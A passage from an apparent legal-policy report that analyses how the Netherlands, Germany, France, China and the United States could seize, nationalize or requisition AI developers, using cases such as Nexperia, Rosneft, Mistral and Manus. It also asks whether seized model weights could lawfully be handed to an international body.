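The Netherlands may also have to compensate Wingtech. In late 2025 Wingtech reportedly gave notice of a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. In May 2026 it said it intended to seek about $8 billion through arbitration, according to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026). Wolters Kluwer doubts that Wingtech could prove expropriation, because the minister had not blocked a major decision. It thinks a claim of unfair treatment is more plausible, but still doubts that the minister's conduct was bad enough to support one. Wingtech's claim would be stronger if the minister had used his powers more.

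An AI developer could split even faster than Nexperia did. Nexperia's Chinese unit needed most of a year to replace its European wafers, but a lab's foreign office and the part controlled by the state could each keep running the model without interruption if they had a copy of the weights and enough chips. A European government that took over a developer would therefore need to secure computing power as well as the headquarters, and most of the best AI chips come from American companies that need the US government's permission to export them.

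### Germany: strong powers over energy companies

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows two kinds of compulsory transfer to the state. Article 14 permits expropriation for the public good if a law sets out the kind and extent of compensation. The amount must balance the public interest against the owner's, and can be less than market value. Article 15 permits "socialization" of land, natural resources and means of production, also with compensation.

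Parliament has never used Article 15. In 2021 about 59% of Berlin voters supported using it to take over large housing companies, and in 2023 most members of an expert commission concluded that this would be lawful. Applying it to an AI developer would raise another question, because lawyers disagree about whether its term "means of production" covers only industry or every kind of business. Data centres and models that write software fit the term reasonably well, but a government that relied on Article 15 would be asking the Federal Constitutional Court to settle the question during the takeover.

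Article 14 is better understood but also hard to use quickly against one company. The Constitutional Court allows a statute to expropriate property directly only in exceptional cases, because the owner then has no official's decision to challenge in the ordinary courts. Parliament would do better to pass a general law and let a ministry apply it. It did this for failing banks in 2009, when it wanted control of the mortgage lender Hypo Real Estate. The government never used the power to expropriate. Its rescue fund bought enough new shares to hold 90% of the company, then forced out the remaining owners under special crisis legislation. Ordinary company law would have required 95%.

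The best German model for taking over an AI lab is the Energy Security Act of 1975, which parliament took about a month to strengthen after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It lets the government put an energy company that runs critical infrastructure under a trustee if there is a danger that the company will otherwise stop doing its job and threaten energy supplies. The trustee can exercise the owners' voting rights and replace managers. A trusteeship lasts up to six months, but the government can renew it. The Act also allows expropriation as a last resort.

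The government has used the act on two Russian-owned groups:

- **Gazprom Germania.** In April 2022, after Gazprom tried to give up this gas trading and storage group to an obscure Russian company, the government appointed a trustee under foreign trade law. In June it moved the trusteeship to the Energy Security Act. By November the group was close to insolvency, so the government cancelled Gazprom's shares and had the company issue new ones to the state.
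- **Rosneft Deutschland.** In September 2022 the government put this group, which had about 12% of Germany's oil refining capacity, under a trustee. Rosneft sued, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in March 2023. The government then kept renewing the trusteeship, so it controlled the company for years while Rosneft still owned it.

The court accepted that banks, suppliers and other partners might stop dealing with Rosneft's German companies because of their Russian owner, which would endanger fuel supplies. It also held that the ministry didn't have to hear Rosneft first, because a warning might have given Rosneft time to move assets out. The German government could make the same argument for not hearing an AI developer first, since a developer can move model weights out of the country much faster than a refinery can move its money.

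But the act covers only energy companies. To put a lab under a trustee, parliament would have to pass a similar law for AI and explain what danger it was preventing. A hostile foreign owner stripping the company's assets would be a good reason. A trusteeship over a successful lab would be harder to justify if the government just wanted its model, and a trustee appointed to keep a company working couldn't easily give away its most valuable property.

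Germany also has a Cold War requisition law that lets authorities demand the use of movable property and some services for defence. It might help the army requisition servers, but it would be a poor basis for taking over a company.

### France: nationalization and requisition

French constitutional law is more favorable to nationalization. The preamble to the 1946 constitution, which is still in force, requires public ownership of any business that becomes a national public service or a de facto monopoly. But the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, also in force, allows the state to take property only for public necessity and with "just and prior" compensation.

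France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, applied these principles in 1982, when President Mitterrand's government wanted to nationalize five industrial groups, two financial companies and dozens of banks. In January the Council accepted parliament's reasons because they contained no obvious error, but it rejected the compensation formula. Among other faults, the formula relied on old share prices without properly allowing for inflation, and ignored the profits of some companies' subsidiaries. Parliament passed a more generous version within weeks, and the Council approved it in February. The Council also accepted payment in government bonds.

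A French government that nationalized an AI developer could therefore expect the Constitutional Council to uphold the nationalization itself, though it would have to set the compensation carefully. The owners could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but its standard of payment reasonably related to value is easier for the state to meet than the Council's.

The 1982 nationalizations also show how owners can use a delay to keep assets from the state. The bill took about five months to become law. During that time, a holding company in Geneva gained control of the Swiss subsidiary of Paribas, one of the two financial companies being nationalized. The Constitutional Council considered any difficulty in enforcing the law abroad a practical matter, not a reason to strike it down. That was legally correct, but the ruling did not recover the Swiss bank.

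Requisition is much faster. France's military planning law of August 2023 lets the cabinet requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree if a current or foreseeable threat endangers the population, the territory or activities essential to the life of the nation. The cabinet can also do so if a threat justifies carrying out France's international defence commitments. The same law strengthened the state's power to put its defence orders ahead of a company's other work.

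The 2023 law is broader than any American seizure law, since it covers services and doesn't require a company to have refused an order. It also covers people, so the government could require engineers to keep a system running. The European Convention's ban on forced labour has an exception for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. This exception would support a short requisition during a cyberattack far better than several years of compulsory research.

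#### Applying French law to Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU's leading developer of general AI models. It supplies the French armed forces. Its shareholders include American investment funds and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11% in 2025.

In a military emergency, the French government could requisition Mistral's models, French servers and technical support. Mistral could seek an urgent ruling from the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which can decide within about 48 hours. The judges would probably allow the requisition if the threat was real and the government took only what it needed. They would be much less likely to allow one that was based on a general worry about falling behind the United States and China, or that had no end date.

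An international project might make requisition easier to justify if its founding treaty was a defence agreement, because a government could then say it was meeting an international commitment. The government would still need to show a threat. A treaty for civilian research wouldn't help in the same way.

Permanent control would require parliament to nationalize Mistral or the state to buy it. The government has recently preferred to buy. It spent almost €10 billion buying out the minority shareholders of the electricity company EDF, and in 2025 it agreed to pay up to €410 million for the supercomputer business of the technology company Atos. Mistral's founders might refuse to sell, but the investment funds that own shares in it will want to sell them at some point.

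Mistral's main shareholders would have less outside help than Wingtech. France and the United States have no investment treaty that lets American funds take France to arbitration, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled out this kind of arbitration between EU investors and member states. But the American government could retaliate, as China did for Wingtech. Mistral depends on Nvidia chips, so a US export ban would halt its expansion within months.

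Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models, so France doesn't need legal power to obtain those. A takeover would mainly be useful for obtaining the unpublished models, the computing power and the staff, who could leave once any requisition ended.

### What EU law adds

The EU treaties don't stop a member state from nationalizing a company. Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves the system of property ownership to each country. But the Court of Justice held in *Essent* (2013) that countries must still respect the EU's other rules when they decide who may own a company.

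The most important of these is the free movement of capital, which also protects investors from outside the EU. The court has often ruled against golden shares, because the special rights they give the state discourage other investors. Governments can defend such measures on grounds of public security, but they have to show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In *Xella* (2023), Hungary failed to convince the court that it needed to block the foreign takeover of a gravel quarry. A government would have a far better case if a developer's AI model could attack power grids, but it would need evidence about that model, not just AI in general.

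State aid rules could cause more trouble after a takeover than during it. If a government puts money into a company on terms a private investor wouldn't accept, it normally needs the European Commission's approval first. Competitors can ask national courts to stop aid that the Commission hasn't approved. The Commission quickly approved €6.3 billion for the former Gazprom Germania in December 2022, but that aid was meant to prevent an energy crisis. A nationalized Mistral might need billions every year to keep up with American labs, and its European rivals would have reason to object.

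Governments could try to avoid these rules through the treaty's security exception, Article 346. It lets a country take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. But the measures must not distort competition in products that aren't specifically for military use. The exception therefore suits a model built for targeting missiles much better than a general model that also has civilian uses, such as writing emails. A government could separate the military version but would then lose the exception for the rest of the company.

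The EU has its own crisis powers, but they give it little control over AI developers. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can require some chip factories to prioritize orders for critical sectors once EU governments have declared a chip shortage crisis. A broader emergency law that began to apply in 2026 lets the Commission ask companies to prioritize goods needed in a crisis, but companies can decline. Neither law lets the Commission seize a model or a company. The EU has established common ownership only of certain nuclear materials, through Euratom.

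These rules are unlikely to prevent a takeover. Cases in the Court of Justice usually take more than a year, so a government could copy the weights long before it lost. EU law would more likely force the government to change the terms of its ownership afterwards, or to recover public money from the company.

### Which state could act fastest and most safely

The table compares what each government could do to a developer on its own territory, starting with the one in the strongest position.

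| State | Fastest existing power | Time needed | What the state gets | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Requisition under the 2023 law | Days | Temporary use of models, servers and staff | No threat serious enough |
| Netherlands | Order under the Goods Availability Act | Days (12 for Nexperia) | A veto over changes | No "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Germany | None designed for technology companies | A month or more for a new law | Control through a trustee, if parliament copies the energy law | Constitutional review of the new law |

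France is the best placed of the three because it can quickly obtain a working model. It is also the only one with a leading developer of general models. Its position is weaker if it wants to keep what it takes, because it would need a nationalization law and a price that the Constitutional Council accepted.

The Dutch government can act as quickly as the French government, but mostly to preserve a company for its owners. It would need a new law to take ownership of a lab. Dutch courts can't strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2013 the finance minister expropriated the bank SNS Reaal overnight under a law for failing banks and offered its investors nothing. The courts let the state keep the bank, but eight years later the Enterprise Chamber awarded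 some of its former bondholders about €805 million.

Germany would be the slowest to act, but its trusteeship over Rosneft is the only use of these emergency powers on a technology or energy company that has clearly survived a challenge in a senior court. If parliament passed a similar law for AI before a crisis, Germany could act faster than the Netherlands and perhaps France. It may have less need for that speed, because its main contribution to a joint project would probably be computing power, and public institutions already run the Jupiter supercomputer.

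## Does China already control its AI developers?

The Chinese government can stop an AI developer from selling itself abroad, launching a product or letting its researchers travel, and the company has little chance of blocking this in court. This is more day-to-day control than any Western government has over its labs. But the state doesn't own DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or most of the country's other leading developers, and its formal power to take one over in peacetime is less clear than people often assume.

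### What the state can formally take

China's constitution protects citizens' lawful private property but lets the state "expropriate or requisition" it in the public interest, in accordance with law and with compensation. Expropriation, unlike requisition, transfers ownership. The Civil Code extends the rule to companies' property and requires "fair and reasonable" compensation.

The words "in accordance with law" are a real condition, at least on paper. Only a statute can set the terms for taking property the state doesn't own, unless the legislature authorizes the State Council, China's cabinet, to regulate the matter before a statute is passed. The Civil Code's detailed provisions cover the expropriation of land and buildings, and the requisition of property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. No Chinese statute seems to deal specifically with taking a healthy technology company's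 shares or model weights in peacetime.

A Chinese official who wanted to nationalize a lab would therefore face a problem like Truman's, but it would be much easier to solve. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress usually meets every two months, and the Communist Party's leaders control what it passes.

The state's powers are clearer in defence. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) lets the state take "equipment, facilities, means of transportation, premises, and other properties" for national defence mobilization. Governments must pay fair and reasonable compensation, but only for "direct economic losses". If the army used a lab's servers for a year, the lab could probably claim for damage to them, but perhaps not for the customers it lost. American owners can claim for lost customers under *Kimball Laundry*.

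China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Datenna (2026), an intelligence brief on the final text, lists the sectors that must provide defence services once the state declares mobilization, including telecoms, network security, energy, and defence research. The list doesn't name AI, but a cloud provider like Alibaba would probably fall under one of these headings. The April draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), also required the state to set up a system for supplying data services during mobilization.

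The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing is preparing a legal framework for mobilizing resources* says that the state can make companies switch to defence production and can temporarily use their property, with compensation for damage or destruction. The new law may also allow permanent takings. In Datenna's translation, its chapter on civilian resources has both "requisition" and "expropriation" in the title, whereas the chapter on civilian resources in the National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) had only "requisition".

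The revision widened the grounds for mobilization less than the Ukrainian service thinks. The service says it added threats to China's unity and "development interests", but the 2010 law already covered unity, and the National Defense Law added development interests in 2020. "Development interests" is vague enough that an American chip embargo might count as a threat to them. But mobilization requires a formal decision by the legislature's Standing Committee, which would alarm China's neighbours, so it would be a strange way to take over a single lab.

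### Duties to assist

Several other laws make companies cooperate with the state without taking their property.

| Law | Operative words | What it compels | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | "necessary support and assistance" | Help for security agencies, police and the military | For property losses, under state rules |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | "support, assist and cooperate" | Help with intelligence work, and use of vehicles, communications equipment and premises | Fees for use of property, and payment for losses |
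| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | "technical support and assistance" | Help from network operators for police and security agencies | None specified |
| Data Security Law (2021) | "shall cooperate" | Access to data for national security or criminal investigations | None specified |

The intelligence law gets the most attention abroad. An agency could probably use it to demand an unpublished model from DeepSeek for an intelligence task, since the duty to "support" intelligence work has no obvious limit. The law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect citizens' rights, so a company could in theory object that a demand went too far. No company is publicly known to have tested this in court.

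These duties are broader than anything in the US Defense Production Act, but they only require help with particular kinds of work. They don't give the state ownership of a model, and using them to make a company spend years training the next one would stretch their meaning.

### How the state influences companies it doesn't own

Most of the government's influence over AI developers comes from ordinary regulation and from the party. Party rules require a party organization in any workplace with at least three full party members, and company law requires the employer to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. The party organization in a private company has no such formal role. It mostly trains members and passes on policy, but it also gives the party a source of information inside the lab.

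Golden shares give the state a formal say in some companies. In 2021 an entity linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to name one of its three directors. In 2023 the press reported that a similar entity had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both stakes are in Chinese subsidiaries that handle online content, not in the parent companies, so they give the state more influence over what people see than over which models the companies train.

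Other state investors look more like ordinary shareholders. In 2025, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the AI developer Zhipu. As minority shareholders, they can lobby Zhipu's management but can't choose it.

Licensing matters more to most labs. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the market. But these rules exempt models that a lab develops without offering them to the public in China, so they don't control training runs.

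The regulator can also investigate a lab after launch. In September 2026 it was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026).

Three earlier cases show how far such powers can go:

- **Ant.** In November 2020, regulators stopped this payments company's record stock market listing two days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. In January 2023 Ma agreed to cut his voting power from more than 50% to about 6%.
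- **Alibaba.** In April 2021 the antitrust regulator fined the company, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position.
- **Didi.** Two days after this ride-hailing company listed in New York in June 2021, the internet regulator opened a security review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

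The Chinese state didn't nationalize any of these companies, but it changed who controlled Ant without buying it. The Pentagon didn't achieve a similar change of control at Anthropic.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The most important AI case is Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research. Engineers at a Beijing company built the early version. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots* describes how the business set up a company in Singapore around 2023, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. That December it announced it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the purchase price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

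In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing. It questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described the travel restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

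On 27 April the commission's security review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it, in an announcement that gave no reasons. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the announcement was one line long and didn't mention Meta.

The legal basis was the national security review of foreign investment. Its rules cover "indirect" investment in Chinese businesses, including deals that give a foreigner control of key technologies. Control includes the ability to materially influence a business's staff or technology, even with less than half the shares (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The office referred to the Manus "project", not to a company. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that the office was looking past the Singapore company to the Chinese business behind it.

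The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) defended the decision, saying the government was stopping companies from "shedding their Chinese identity just before heading offshore".

China could have used its technology export controls instead, but they may not have covered Manus. The official catalogue's entry on AI interaction interfaces applies only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. Chambers therefore warns against assuming that China controls exports of all AI technology.

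*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Manus had lost access to Meta's data systems and its founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently, and it deleted some of the data from its time at Meta. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the founders had regained control by September, but that the company's ownership was unsettled and Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

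China reversed the American company Meta's purchase of a company in Singapore. It could do this partly because both sides had something to lose in China: the founders were there, and Meta earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from Chinese advertisers. Singapore didn't resist. A minister there said the decision hadn't violated local laws, according to Caixin Global's *Singapore says China didn't violate local laws* (2026). If the founders had stayed in Singapore and the buyer had no business in China, they might have been able to ignore the order.

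The order also gave the state no shares in Manus and no copy of its software, and it didn't bring the team back to China, so, like other bans, it gave the state nothing to pool in an international project.

China has since made this kind of exit harder. A 2026 regulation on outbound investment lets the State Council review overseas investments and asset transfers for national security and order investors to dispose of shares, according to The Jerusalem Post. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks a deal could fall under the regulation if the founders need to be in China, even briefly. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* explains that the securities regulator is also pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly rather than through offshore holding companies.

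### Travel limits on researchers

In early 2025 the press reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. By May 2026, leading AI staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba reportedly needed official approval to travel abroad. In September the authorities extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). It wasn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. China had previously used such limits mostly for managers of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields.

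A new regulation also took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the citizen has broken rules, such as those on export control or technology trade, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026).

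This is narrower than some alarmed reactions suggested. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that officials need an actual violation and can't ban people just because of their job or employer. However, the ban has no fixed length.

If that interpretation is right, Article 4 doesn't explain the travel limits on DeepSeek's staff. The limits began before the article existed, and staff apparently faced them because of their jobs. Officials may have relied on an older law that lets them stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving the country. Or the limits may not be formal bans. Song and Guan distinguish bans that border officials enforce from an employer's internal rules about travel approval and passports. If a lab keeps its researchers' passports after a call from a ministry, the state gets most of the effect of a ban without issuing a decision that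 anyone could challenge.

Travel limits make it easier for China than for the United States to keep trained researchers in the country. But Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists could respond by leaving early in their careers, before anyone thinks they are important enough to stop.

### Challenging the state in court

Chinese companies can sue government bodies, including over expropriation, requisition and compensation. Homeowners often sue local governments over demolitions and sometimes win. But a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the government's action, so a court is unlikely to stop a seizure before it takes effect. Courts also can't hear challenges to acts of state in areas such as defence, and can't strike down a statute for violating the constitution.

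Security reviews of foreign investment are even harder to challenge, because the Foreign Investment Law makes the decisions final. Manus and Meta could neither ask for reconsideration nor sue.

Chambers points out that a company can still try to persuade officials before they decide. It can consult them before filing, explain why the deal is safe, change its plans or accept conditions. On this view, a prohibition usually means that negotiations have failed. That is plausible, but the published decision doesn't show whether there were any negotiations over Manus.

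People who can't leave the country have somewhat better rights on paper. Under Article 6 of the new regulation, officials must give them written notice of the facts and reasons for a formal ban and how to challenge it. But officials can skip the notice if it might affect national security, which they could easily claim in the case of an AI researcher.

More importantly, the courts answer to the party. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* describes the judicial system as not meaningfully independent of the party. Companies also can't bring an ordinary administrative lawsuit against a party committee. A lab might therefore win a case against a district government that demanded an illegal fee, but it would have almost no chance against a decision the national leadership cared about.

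The Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first statute devoted to private business, took effect in May 2025 and helps companies mainly in local disputes. It repeats that the state must follow legal limits and procedures when it takes property, and must pay fair and reasonable compensation. It also restricts how officials freeze companies' assets and enforce the law outside their own regions, after some indebted local governments had pursued entrepreneurs from other provinces to raise money. These rules give an AI startup useful protection against extortion by a distant city. But the law also affirms the party's leadership and leaves the security reviews and intelligence duties in place.

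### Could Beijing take any lab at will?

A lot of evidence suggests that China could control its AI developers. The government humbled Ant and Alibaba, undid a completed foreign sale and kept researchers from leaving the country, and no court interfered. The lack of a statute on nationalizing AI developers may not matter much, because officials may act first and get a law later. Domino Theory observes that Beijing often passes laws to codify what officials already do.

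Others think this treats the Chinese state as more unified than it is. In January 2026 the commerce ministry listed five areas of law that the Manus deal might have violated, including export control and data transfers. Three months later the planning commission blocked the deal under its own security review. In between, the ministry said it didn't know about the limits on the founders. The ministry may have been avoiding the question, or the agencies may not have coordinated.

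Local governments compete for AI companies, invest in them and depend on them for jobs and tax revenue. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, would have good reason to resist a ministry that wanted to move DeepSeek's chips or staff to Beijing. Its resistance could stop a single ministry, though it wouldn't stop Xi Jinping.

Offshore ownership complicates a full takeover. Foreign investors in Alibaba own shares in a Cayman Islands company, which controls the Chinese businesses through subsidiaries and contracts. Beijing could take the businesses, servers and licences in China, but it couldn't easily take the Cayman shares or data centres abroad, so Alibaba could end up split between governments, much as Nexperia did. A takeover would also make foreigners much less willing to invest in other Chinese technology companies. DeepSeek would be easier to take over because it grew out of a Chinese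 hedge fund and has depended much less on foreign money.

The risk of slowing innovation probably restrains Beijing most. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but that a nationalized lab could still fall behind if it lost its best researchers or had to spend its time reporting to officials. China's leaders seem to take this risk seriously. In February 2025, after the campaign against technology companies had damaged business confidence for years, Xi invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with entrepreneurs.

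The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. As the first view holds, neither a court nor the lack of a statute would stop China's top leaders if they were determined to take a lab. But "at will" is an exaggeration, because the leaders would lose something by doing so, and the ministries and city governments that deal with labs from day to day can't take them at will.

### What nationalization would add

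Formal nationalization would add little to what Beijing can already do. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models, so the state can download those like anyone else. It can probably obtain unpublished models through companies' legal duties to assist the state. Export rules and security reviews also let it block many transfers of technology abroad.

The Chinese state mainly lacks direct control over what labs research. If it owned the labs, it could choose their managers, cancel commercial products and combine several labs' chips for one enormous training run. Combining chips would be especially valuable in China, where American export controls have made the best ones scarce. But the state can achieve some of this by building its own data centres and deciding which labs may use them. The Cairo Review describes state-owned companies already expanding their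 computing capacity and drawing private labs into national projects.

State ownership might also help Beijing if a lab refused to work with the military. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the labs are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, though a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. But Beijing would probably get its way without buying or seizing the company, because a Chinese lab that rejected the army's terms could hardly win an injunction as Anthropic did.

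The Cairo Review lists five situations in which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with different priorities.
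- Labs move too much of their computing or ownership abroad.

Even then, it expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, a stronger party presence and mandatory access to models, and to nationalize a lab only if these measures failed. This seems right for most of the situations listed. The fourth is the most likely exception, because a government that thought it was losing a decisive race might want to merge its labs quickly, and owning them would make that easier. But nationalization wouldn't give it the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and it would give foreign governments another reason to cut off the labs' access to them.

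## Can seized AI assets be handed to an international body?

A US president who had lawfully seized a lab's model weights would still need legal authority to give them to an international body, because a law that lets officials take a model for national defence doesn't necessarily let them share it with other governments. The safest solution is a single act of Congress that covers the seizure and the handover. Presidents have moved frozen foreign money under similar laws, and allied governments have pooled patents they took from Germany. But that property belonged to foreign states or wartime enemies, and an American AI developer could object much more effectively.

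### Who can give away US government property

The Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress "dispose of" territory and other property belonging to the United States. If officials took title to a model's weights, the weights would become federal property, and the president would need a statute or a treaty to give them away.

U.S. arms export law might already cover some handovers. It lets the president sell military equipment from Defense Department stocks to friendly countries and international organizations, and a model built for the military could count as such equipment. But the buyer must promise not to pass the equipment on without the president's consent, which would be awkward for a body meant to share models among its members.

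A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present but doesn't go to the House of Representatives. President Carter used a treaty to return the Panama Canal, and 60 members of the House sued to stop him. They argued that both houses had to approve the loss of federal property. The D.C. Circuit ruled for Carter, two to one, in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978).

The majority pointed out that the clause says Congress "shall have Power" to dispose of property, but doesn't say that only Congress has that power. The Constitution uses the same words for regulating foreign trade, and treaties often regulate foreign trade. The delegates who wrote the Constitution also considered requiring the whole legislature to approve the loss of territory, but settled on a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Earlier treaties had given federal land to Native American tribes, and some property to Panama, without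 a separate statute.

Judge MacKinnon dissented. He put the canal property's value at about $8 billion. Everyone agreed that Carter would have needed the House's approval to give Panama that much money, and MacKinnon saw no reason why giving away property of the same value should be easier. He also quoted Supreme Court opinions that described Congress's power over federal property as exclusive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so *Edwards* is good authority for a treaty transfer but doesn't settle the question.

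The ruling would help an AI project less than it seems to, for several reasons:

- It covers only self-executing treaties, which take effect without further legislation. The Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing.
- A treaty can't spend money. The project would need money for computing power and staff, so the House would get a vote on that anyway.
- The canal was already in American hands. *Edwards* doesn't decide whether a treaty can authorize the government to take property from a private owner.
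- The ruling says nothing in favour of an executive agreement, which a president can sign without the Senate.

A treaty is also hard to pass. The Senate approved the Panama treaties with 68 votes, one more than Carter needed. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, so a statute may be easier to pass as well as safer in court.

### Whether a gift to other countries is a public use

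A lab could argue that "public use" in the Takings Clause means use by the American public, and that Congress can't take an American company's property to give it to foreigners.

Courts would probably reject the argument that handing seized AI assets to an international body is not a public use. They require only a conceivable public purpose, and avoiding a dangerous AI race would be one even if other countries also benefited. Congress has also authorized a similar taking before. In a 1963 treaty, the United States agreed to give Mexico part of El Paso, Texas, to settle a border dispute. A 1964 act let officials buy or condemn the private land needed for the transfer, and thousands of residents had to move. The precedent is imperfect because Mexico had a serious claim to the land, while no foreign government has a claim to Claude.

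The lab would have a better case if the United States got little in return. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law what the country expects to gain, such as access to the project's models and a share of the votes. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it would be hard to call the handover a gift.

### Which export and secrecy rules would need waivers

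Export rules would be the easiest to deal with because the executive branch controls them. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's exports with one letter in June 2026 and could permit a handover just as quickly. Its rules already have an exception for equipment and software sent to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear body, for nuclear inspections. Commerce could write a similar exception for an AI project. Because of the deemed export rule, the exception would have to cover the project's foreign staff in the United States as well as shipments abroad.

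If the government had classified the model, the president could approve sharing it with foreign governments, normally after they had agreed on how to protect it. A model trained on secret nuclear weapons data would be harder to share, because the Atomic Energy Act separately restricts giving Restricted Data to other countries.

The Trade Secrets Act could also obstruct a handover. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets that they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Officials could argue that weights the government owns are no longer the lab's secret, but a seizure would probably also bring in training records, customers' data and suppliers' confidential information, and the government might not own all of that. A handover law should therefore specify what officials may share and with whom.

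### Iranian, Iraqi and Russian assets

#### Iran, 1981

In November 1979, after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, President Carter froze Iran's property in the United States. In January 1981 Iran agreed to release the hostages. In return, Carter ordered banks to send Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for return to Iran, and agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran to a new international tribunal.

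One of those companies, Dames & Moore, said Iran owed it $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. Carter cancelled the court orders it had obtained to tie up Iranian banks' property as security. President Reagan then suspended the claims that the tribunal could hear. The Supreme Court upheld both presidents' actions eight days after it heard the case. According to the opinion on FindLaw, IEEPA authorized Carter to cancel the security and order the transfer. The law didn't authorize Reagan to suspend the company's claim, but the Court allowed it because Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims.

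Iran owned the assets throughout, and the US government never took title. The Court said in a footnote that IEEPA doesn't let a president take title to property, but does let him "permanently dispose" of it by ordering its transfer. A government lawyer could use this to argue that a president can order a lab to send its weights directly to an international body. The weights would never become federal property, so the Property Clause wouldn't apply.

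The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a lab's foreign shareholders probably don't have such an interest in the lab's assets. In Dames & Moore v. Regan, the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's order transferring frozen Iranian assets, but Carter was returning property to its owner. Nothing in the case suggests that a president can take an American company's property and give it to someone else.

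The Court left open whether suspending the claims was a taking. It confirmed only that American companies could sue the US government for compensation. A lab whose weights the government sent abroad could do the same, even if the government described the handover as foreign policy.

#### Iraq, 2003

Iraq is a clearer example of a government taking title to property and then using it for an international purpose. In the White House order *Confiscating and Vesting Certain Iraqi Property* (2003), President George W. Bush found that the United States and Iraq were in armed hostilities and confiscated money that the Iraqi government, its central bank and other state bodies held in frozen American accounts. Title passed to the Treasury under IEEPA's confiscation clause.

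The order left out money that creditors with court judgments had already claimed. Relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 later won a judgment against Iraq and tried to collect it from the confiscated money. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against them in 2003 because the money by then belonged to the United States. Taking title therefore protected the money from later claims, which ordering a transfer might not have done.

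According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Bush, 2003), United Nations Security Council Resolution 1483 then required UN members to freeze the former regime's assets and transfer them to the Development Fund for Iraq. This obliged even governments with no dispute of their own with Iraq to hand over the assets. The Security Council could in theory do the same for an AI project, but any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution.

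#### Russia, 2024

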